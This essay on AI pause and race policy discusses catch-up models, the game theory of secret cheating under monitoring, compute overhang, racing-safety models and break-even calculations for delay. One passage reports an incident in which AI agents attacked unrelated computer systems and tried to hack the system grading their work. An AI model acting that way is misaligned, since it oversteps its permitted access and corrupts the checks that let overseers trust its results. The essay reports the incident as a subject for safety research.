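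dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γ_B t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and t is time in months. Everything before the plus sign represents the follower's own research. Its starting speed depends on a_B, and it speeds up at the rate γ_B as the follower gets more compute. The factor φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents the further speedup as better AI helps with research.

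The rest of the equation is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap by learning from the leader (10.6% in Gan's example). If the follower overtakes the leader, there is nothing left to learn, and diffusion stops.

At the start, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader then halts, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows and relies more on its own, much slower research. Closing the six-month gap therefore takes 12 months.

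A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, gives the catch-up time as a formula:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If catching up takes 12 months, a lead of four months implies that diffusion provides 94% of the follower's progress, and a lead of eight months implies 58%.

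Nobody has measured these shares. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from estimates by Lifland and colleagues, then chose a_B and δ to fit them. The 81% follows from the judgments behind those estimates, so it isn't independent evidence that diffusion matters so much.

Gan's follower may also be too weak to represent China. Its own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, whereas China has roughly an eighth or a ninth of American compute. If China had an eighth and devoted the same share of it to research as America does, Gan's assumptions would make China's own research about 35% as fast as America's at the same capability, compared with 13% for the follower in Gan's example. Gan's results for more self-reliant followers suggest that such a country would catch up in about eight or nine months.

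### If the leader slows without stopping

A leader that only slows down may keep its lead. In Gan's example, the leader normally uses half of its compute for capability research. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and still never fall behind, as long as compute grew equally fast in both countries. Against a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute, the same formula gives a minimum share of about 6%.

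The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose is above both figures. On this model, the United States could adopt the cap alone and stay ahead, and the world's frontier would slow about as much as American research did. This result is more encouraging than a comparison of the cap's one-year delay with a lead of about six months, which ignores how much the follower would slow down. The lead would still shrink, leaving the United States less time to react if something went wrong.

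The timing of the slowdown matters too. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or loss of control over AI, if the leading country develops AI alone at full speed. The chance is 80% if both countries race. A waiting period in the leading country lowers the risk from its own AI to 68% if Gan leaves out the follower, but raises the risk to the world to 87% if the follower is racing.

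The waiting period does this because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower, which Gan assumes does less safety research, can then catch up while both have very capable AI. If the leader instead devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the risk to the world falls to 41%. All these figures except the leader's own 75% and 68% assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk is 86% even if the leader keeps to those fixed shares, and 99% in an unrestrained race.

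A government that wants more time to slow down can also try to slow the follower. In the simpler version of the model, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the full version, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Better safeguards against distillation might therefore gain as much time as tighter chip controls, though Gan does not model the cost of either.

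### How long a shared pause could last

If both countries stop capability research, neither falls behind. But either could resume in secret, and Gan shows that this becomes more tempting as the pause goes on. Chip factories keep working, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The model uses an elasticity of 0.5 for research compute, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. The time a secret project needs to reach the leader's frozen capability therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

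Gan then asks whether the two governments would still choose to cooperate. Each scores 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and monitoring does not expose it in time, it scores 3.2 and the government that waited scores 0.6. If monitoring does expose it in time, the other country restarts its own research and both score 1.0.

Cheating therefore yields 3.2 if it is not discovered in time and 1.0 if it is. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because the average outcome then equals the 2.5 from cooperating. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to discover cheating, so monitoring must become more intense to keep the chance at 32%.

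Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring to keep the agreement going. At the price Gan assumes, the necessary monitoring costs more than 1.5 once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9.

The agreement could extend the date by requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with checks that they do. This would make cooperation safer, raising its score from 2.5 to 2.6, and give both countries reason to cooperate until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the date by more. The table shows how the date changes when Gan varies one input at a time.

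| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Verified, equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The time to answer cheating by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
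| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The model stops applying at 31.8 months because, after that point, the example's 36-month pause would end before a secret project could catch up. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so on Gan's inputs it would need cheaper monitoring or some other way to keep the catch-up time from shrinking as quickly.

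These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the scores, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and the elasticity, and says there is no evidence on how much governments value survival and control. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. Gan also assumes that, throughout the pause, the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated.

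Another assumption is that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it during the pause. In the example, a follower that overtook the leader would have nobody left to learn from, and a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be the first to surpass human scientists, in month 39.6. If the race were only about reaching that point first, a secret project would gain the follower little.

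The result also depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be. When Gan assumes they believe the risk is 80%, as in the rest of the model, they have reason to cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader thinks racing is so dangerous that it would rather let its rival advance than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter the rival.

Even where cooperation is worthwhile in the model, a government might not accept a 68% chance that cheating goes unnoticed until it is too late. Cutting that chance to 10% would require monitoring about six times as intense. By Gan's figures, that monitoring would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement, even at the start.

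### Compute overhang

Growing compute could also cause problems after a pause that both sides honoured. A compute overhang is compute that accumulates while research is restrained and allows faster progress afterwards. The idea became prominent in the debate over the 2023 pause letter. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that algorithms might improve slightly more slowly during a pause while hardware kept getting faster and cheaper, so developers could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. Researchers would then see fewer models of intermediate capability and have less time to learn from each.

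A comment on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives an example in which each new generation of Nvidia's graphics chips is four times as good as the last and three generations appear during a three-year pause, so the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. That pace is probably too fast for those chips, since Nvidia took about two years to get from the 3090 to the 4090, the two models behind the fourfold figure. But Gan's assumption that total compute doubles every six months also gives a 64-fold increase in three years.

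Gan's formula for the speed of a secret project can also describe an open project that restarts after a pause. The table applies it to the 18 months that the leader would normally need to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, assuming that compute grows as usual during the pause and that research returns to full speed immediately afterwards.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Time needed after restart | Net delay |
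|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 4× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64× | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A two-year pause therefore delays the final milestone by only about a year and squeezes 18 months of progress into six and a half months. The people in charge would have little time to notice and correct problems during the most dangerous stage. If they had also achieved little during the pause, they could be worse off than without it.

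This calculation assumes that developers can use the extra compute immediately. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a laboratory, after a pause in larger training runs, would jump to where it would have been anyway or resume its old rate of progress from where it stopped. The post suggests the answer is "somewhere in the middle" but leaves open where. Developers would still have to build and debug each larger system, which takes time however many chips they have.

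Critics of the overhang argument say it mistakes a side effect of a pause for the main effect. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* accepts that progress may be faster after a pause, but argues that the pause is harmful only if the rebound is so fast that researchers understand less about safety at the same level of capability than they would have without a pause. In the table, a longer pause always postpones the final milestone, which is consistent with part of this reply. Whether the extra time outweighs the faster progress afterward depends on how much people learn during the pause.

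In Gan's example they learn a great deal, and a two-year pause in both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, despite the rebound. But this result also depends on the assumption that the country that finishes first ends the danger from the other. If both countries continue until they finish, the chance is still 79%, because the follower does only half as much safety research as the leader.

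History gives little support to the overhang argument. Heninger (2023) looked for past cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and answered "No". A possible exception came up in the discussion of that piece. Data on naval tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the American navy between the world wars, when treaties limited warships, and perhaps for the Italian navy, but for no other great power. But the approach of war would also explain a sudden burst of shipbuilding. Examples may be lacking because few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on one input that improves so fast for other reasons.

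### Limiting the rebound

The most direct way to prevent an overhang is to stop chips from accumulating. Monitoring chips, as the draft treaty requires, does not by itself limit their number. If governments also froze the number of chips, research could restart at roughly its old speed, and the catch-up time in Gan's model would not shrink during the pause. But a freeze would deprive hospitals, schools and businesses of computing power they could have used to run existing models.

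Governments could instead let compute grow during a pause and then restart research gradually. After a two-year pause in Gan's example, the leader has 16 times as much compute. If the regulator limited capability research to about 3% of that, instead of the usual 50%, the leader would have the same research compute as before the pause. The regulator could then raise the limit so that research compute grew at its old rate, and the remaining progress would take about 18 months instead of six and a half. Customers and safety researchers could use the other chips in the meantime.

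Researchers could keep finding better algorithms during a pause that banned only large training runs. A gradual restart would also need to account for these algorithms, because a limit on research compute that ignored them would allow faster progress than intended.

These plans work only if governments are still cooperating when the pause ends. If the agreement collapsed, each country would have reason to put every available chip into research immediately, and no schedule for a gradual restart would stop it. Lifland and colleagues call the stored compute "dry tinder" and warn that it could cause very rapid progress after such a collapse. They favour "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both countries would lose the chips built during the agreement if it broke down. Each government would have to be confident that its rival would also lose its chips, and agree to put its own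 at risk before knowing whether the agreement would last.

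## What common rules gain for safety

Governments would have reason to put their own chips at risk, or to accept long delays, only if slowing down together made AI much safer. Supporters of coordination say a shared rule lets a developer take care without losing to a careless rival, and gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches a given level of capability. A rule can do one without the other. If every developer had to test its models before release, none could get ahead by skipping the tests, but research might go on as fast as before. A cap on research compute would slow everyone, but developers might do nothing useful for safety in the meantime.

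### Why racing developers take less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where taking precautions slows a team down. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

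A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is the level of enmity, which ranges from 0 if the teams don't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2, e is 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all five choose complete safety, each has a 20% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.2. A team that cuts its safety level to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 25%. Even with a 10% risk of disaster if it wins, its expected payoff rises to 0.225. The other teams can make the same calculation, so they all reduce their safety levels.

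With n teams, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, which is worth ε × s × e/µ to that team. The cut costs it ε/n, since its own carelessness matters only if it wins. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1

With five teams, s is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Because every team has cut safety by the same amount, each still has a 20% chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen to 0.08. A rule that kept every team at complete safety would raise all their payoffs without changing their chances of winning, but it would need enforcement because any team could still gain by cheating. With only two teams, each expects to win half the time and so has more to lose from a disaster, and the formula gives complete safety without any rule.

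The table shows the risk of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Teams that know only their own capability take more risk the weaker they are. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 10 and e is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

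These percentages are illustrations. The model assumes that any team could make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. Nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI completely safe, even by working slowly. A rule can remove the penalty for taking care, but developers would still need to know what precautions to take.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

Many proposed rules require developers to disclose what their models can do. The table suggests that disclosure alone could be harmful, since two teams with full enmity are more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how much luck is involved. In the earlier model the highest score always wins. In theirs, two states compete, and state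 i beats state j with probability

exp(m × k_i) / [exp(m × k_i) + exp(m × k_j)]

Let k be a state's capability minus its safety level, and let m measure how decisive a small lead in k is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of states' capabilities makes the race safer unless m is high. In their main example, it stops helping at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 in k gives a state a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and close rivals gain too little from cutting corners on safety to do it.

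Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race. But when the Soviets publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States could see it was slightly behind and rushed to catch up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

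Frontier AI may be a fairly decisive race, because developers can predict reasonably well how much capability more compute will bring. If so, disclosing capabilities without limiting what developers do next could increase the danger. But a limit is hard to keep without disclosure. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Combining disclosure with a limit therefore seems safer than requiring disclosure alone.

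Sharing the research itself could have a stronger effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories and finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. But Gan points out that in practice companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

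### When rivals might slow down anyway

Fudenberg and Koh also ask whether two profit-seeking firms might restrain themselves without government. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets too far ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, slowing down together is a stable outcome and racing forever is not. In between, both are stable, so firms might race only because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

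Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to countries in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development. Suppose a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has a strong reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. A country that values extinction at 0 and its own victory at 1 would do better to wait with its rival if it values the shared outcome above 0.56.

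On those numbers, an agreement mainly has to convince each country that the other will wait, which is easier than deterring cheating by a country that would always rather rush. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails for a government that doesn't believe in the danger, since it might rush whatever its rival did.

Taking care may also be less of a competitive disadvantage for a company than it is in race models. Amodei says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". But he also wants legislation to slow the whole industry, so he evidently does not think this effect is strong enough by itself.

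### How much of the gain comes from time

Gan's model of competing laboratories includes both gains. It covers the same stretch of progress as the two-country model, ending with AI that surpasses human scientists. Three racing laboratories reach that point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%.

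At racing speed, one more month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. That is a large benefit for one month, but a laboratory that slowed down alone would be the only one to lose ground, while its rivals would get most of the benefit. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, so the total risk falls much less than under a common rule.

In the model, more safety research without more time achieves less. If all three laboratories raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of dedicated compute, so five times the compute produces only 1.6 times the learning. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House accord's audits to lower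 risk somewhat but doesn't expect the accord to slow the race.

The rule that produces the 4.1% is extreme. By Gan's formula, laboratories that took 69 months could use only about 0.06% of their compute for capability research, compared with 50% in the race. A 15% cap, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would lengthen the 18 months to only about 25 months. Gan's rule also counts only the laboratories' potential gains and losses, so it omits what their customers would lose by waiting.

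The 18 months and the 75% are the same borrowed judgments as in the two-country model, and Gan set the laboratories' sensitivity to competition so that they would spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't be used to measure how strong competition is. It does show that if the danger is high and safety research steadily reduces it, a shared delay can be worth far more than any delay a laboratory would choose alone.

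### What researchers would do with the time

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) observes that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks extra time in 2023 would have brought little protection. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

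He thinks current models are worth studying because they go wrong in revealing ways. In one recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the system that graded its work. Researchers can look for the causes of such behaviour and test whether a change in training prevents it, which they could not do with models too weak to misbehave in that way.

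A critic could use this argument against slowing down now. If the models of 2023 were too weak to show us much about those of 2026, today's models may be too weak to show us much about superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race but presents this as one of the arguments for the other side. Stronger models are better subjects for safety research and can also do some of it themselves. If safety research advances mainly because models improve, slowing core research would slow safety research too.

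The more safety progress comes from stronger models, rather than from time spent studying existing ones, the more this undermines the case for delay. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. If three-quarters came from stronger models, doubling the time between one capability level and the next would increase the safety progress made in between by only 25%. If three-quarters came from time, the increase would be 75%. In the main version of Gan's model, all of it comes from time, so doubling the time doubles the progress.

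Researchers may first need a model strong enough to show a problem, and then time to understand it. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, which suggests that researchers could make use of more time now, without waiting for better models. AI systems that do safety research need time too. Carlsmith considers these systems essential because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but argues that it still matters how long the systems have to work before the next stage of development.

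Safety research's need for stronger models counts most against a cap on training runs, which would stop those models from appearing. It is a weaker objection to a waiting period. SB 27's wait exempts safety work, so safety researchers would get both the stronger models and some extra time to study them.

Whether there are common rules also affects when to slow down. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the safety-minded companies in the lead to pause together as late as they can, so that they can use nearly superintelligent AI for alignment research. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that building dangerous AI first in order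 to make it safe amounts to racing.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives a practical reason to start earlier, comparing a late stop to braking at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expected. A common rule would remove part of Alexander's reason for waiting, because leading companies would no longer have to save a few months for the end. They would still have to judge when models were strong enough to be worth studying at length.

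Companies would also have to use the delay for safety. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a company that pauses should move its capability researchers to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody else pauses. A common rule could let many of these researchers stay in their new work, though they might take some time to become useful in it.

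### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Moving researchers to safety work may slow capability progress less than it seems, because some safety methods also make models better. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method became part of ChatGPT and made chatbots far more useful.

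It is also hard to tell from test scores whether safety research has made AI safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and tests of general capability. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and training compute. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only trained a larger model. Newer benchmarks may be better, but even one that doesn't track capability may be a poor measure of safety.

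The study argues for judging research by whether it improves safety more than it improves everything else. By that standard, human feedback might still count as safety research if it made models easier to control faster than it made them dangerous. Reasonable people disagree about whether it did.

This overlap weakens the case for simply exempting safety research from a limit. If a tenth of research compute went to exempt safety projects, and those projects raised capability half as much per chip as ordinary research, they would add the equivalent of 5% of research compute to what the limit allowed. But a definition as broad as Larsen and Dean's would hold back some of the research the delay was meant to help. Research on detecting deception or keeping a model under control seems less likely to raise capability than research on making models follow instructions, though a developer can also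 deploy a model more widely once it is easier to control.

### How much time would be enough

Lifland doubts that Amodei's extra year or two would be enough for researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, adds that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. That makes it hard to tell when a delay has been long enough.

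Part of the disagreement is about how far to reduce the danger. In Gan's model, each month of safety research at the usual level multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.92. One extra year would cut the danger to 36% of what it would have been, and two years to 13%. That would be a great reduction, as Amodei says, but cutting it to 1% would take about four and a half years, which is closer to Lifland's view that a very small risk requires many years.

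The assumed rate of learning may be badly wrong. Gan chose it to match another judgment in the AI Futures Project's worked example, that strict safety rules would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned half as fast, two extra years would achieve only what one does in the model. If they learned nothing, delay would make things worse, because people would spend longer with models that were already dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates that a regulator could promise both a maximum monthly risk and a deadline for ending the delay only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as its own model assumes.

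Each year of delay is unlikely to add the same amount of safety. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable, since researchers would solve the easier problems first. Automated safety researchers might speed up the work later, if people could trust their results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is very uncertain whether alignment under race conditions is nearly hopeless or difficult but achievable. Someone that uncertain has reason to want more time but can't say how much.

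Some people think today's researchers could not solve alignment however long they had. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to use a pause to enhance human intelligence, so that the enhanced people can work on it. Carlsmith expects any biological version to take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Simulating human brains on computers might be faster, but he thinks reliable simulations are a long way off.

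An agreement may not last long enough for any of these plans. In Gan's two-country model, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 25.5 months, even with verified, equal safety research in both countries. That is less than half the time needed to cut the danger to 1%.

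## Whether slower core research is a real cost

Delaying research can sacrifice benefits even when it makes AI safer, but a year of lost research need not mean a year of lost benefits. Ng's patients and pupils could get more out of today's models while researchers waited to build the next ones. Their loss would depend on which benefits need new methods, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much danger the delay removes.

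### Delay in research and delay in benefits

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of work with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, divides a technology's path into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build it into a product, such as a code editor, a stage Narayanan calls innovation. Early adopters try the product, and eventually whole organisations adapt to it. He calls these last two stages "diffusion", here meaning spread through the economy rather than from one developer to another. Core research belongs almost entirely to the first stage.

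In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. A rule on core research would delay the next model, but a firm could still adopt a tool built on the last one, and that work might take years.

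People can be slow to use AI capabilities that are already available. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so many users had been missing a benefit because the product hadn't made it easy to get. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but obstacles to adoption such as habit, regulation and liability don't disappear when a better model comes out.

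A delay in research can still do harm when adoption is slow, however. A law firm that has not yet adopted the useful tools already available loses little if no new model appears for a year. But suppose a stronger model designs a drug, and trials then take six years whenever they start. If the model arrives a year late, the drug will also arrive a year late.

Some benefits require stronger models. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. The much weaker models of 2023 could not have done that, so a lasting pause at GPT-4's level would have prevented it. Other benefits require cheaper models. If Z.AI's GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size, a hospital could get the same service from fewer chips. That saving probably comes at least partly from better methods, so it is also a benefit of core research.

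Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of invention matters fairly little, even if AI learns to improve itself, because institutions and law impose many of the limits on its effects. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI may differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. If stronger AI could also build the products and help organisations adapt, it would speed up every stage, and a delay in core research would hold up far more of the benefits.

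### A break-even calculation

Suppose a good outcome has some value and a catastrophe leaves nothing. Without a delay, the chance of catastrophe is p. Waiting a year gives up a fraction c of the value of a good outcome, but lowers the chance of catastrophe by d. The delay is worth having if

(1 − p + d)(1 − c) > 1 − p

which is the same as

d > c(1 − p)/(1 − c)

If a year's delay gives up 1% of the value of a good outcome (c) and the chance of losing everything is 10% (p), the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than 0.91 percentage points (d). As a rough rule, a delay that gives up 1% of a good outcome has to lower the chance of losing everything by about one point. The required reduction is smaller when the danger is great, because the good outcome is then less likely and the delay gives up less on average.

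The right value of c depends on whose interests count. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, a year's wait matters mostly because some other disaster might strike first. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at roughly 0.1%. Someone who counts only people alive now might use their death rate, since anyone who dies during the wait misses the good outcome. Carlsmith uses 0.75% a year, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 2.5%.

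The table shows how many percentage points a year's delay must take off the chance of catastrophe. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | If the year costs 0.1% | If the year costs 1% | If the year costs 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.0 | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.3 |

If the danger is only 1% and a year of delay loses 1%, the delay has to remove the danger completely to break even. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, criticises advocates who talk as though restraint would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, however slowly that risk was falling. He also thinks it can be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before ending a pause. When the danger is higher, he thinks reducing it by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year would be easy for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

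Each further year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough to outweigh what the delay loses. Suppose the danger starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, so the first year removes two percentage points. If each year of delay loses 1% of the value of a good outcome, waiting remains worthwhile for eight years. By then the danger is below 9%, and another year would remove too little. Waiting is worthwhile for 29 years if the annual loss is 0.1%, but even one full year is too long if the loss is 2.5%. If research removed only a hundredth of the remaining danger each year, even the first year of delay would not be worthwhile at a 1% annual loss.

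In Gan's model of racing laboratories, a delay easily passes the test. A one-month delay that loses a twelfth of 1% needs to lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points, and in the model it lowers that chance by about two points. But a sceptic who doubts Gan's assumed rate of learning could accept the calculation and still reject the delay.

The harm from waiting could also grow. Carlsmith notes that the danger of biological catastrophe may rise as AI gives more people the relevant skills, which would make a long wait more harmful even in the view of people who care mostly about the distant future. On the other hand, c should include only benefits that depend on new research. If existing models would lead to a cure for a disease anyway, a rule on core research doesn't delay the cure.

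### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Economists have asked similar questions with more elaborate models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, considers an AI that makes people 10% richer for every year it runs but might kill everyone. It is worth running for longer as long as

δ × v < g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, running the AI for a year carries a risk equivalent to losing 6% of consumption and brings a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying more, so v rises, and society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10.

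How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious but equally standard assumption, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, society should not run the AI at all under either assumption.

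Jones then considers a single gamble that also brings medical advances. On the cautious assumption, growth of 10% a year justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better it can make anyone's life. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods do.

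In the case of infinite consumption, giving more weight to future generations makes society more careful only if AI brings no medical advances. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

This surprising result comes from comparing only two options, using AI now and never using it. Jones points out that the model leaves out a third option, delaying until the risk is lower, which may be better. For future generations, the difference between a short delay and never using AI is enormous, since they would lose very little by the wait. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction found that some pause was best in certain cases.

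In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. They assume a 20% chance of a disaster in which the harm exceeds what the technology produces and half of the sectors using it can't switch back. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without one therefore lowers the chance that it is coming, to about 8% after 20 years.

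On these assumptions, the economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt a technology that adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years for one that adds 1.8 points. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The long-run gains are also so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm.

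These results are about adoption, so they are a weak argument for slowing invention. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use, or letting low-risk sectors adopt the technology before high-risk ones, and a government could do either without restricting core research. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. They say that if people learn mainly by using it, early experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile.

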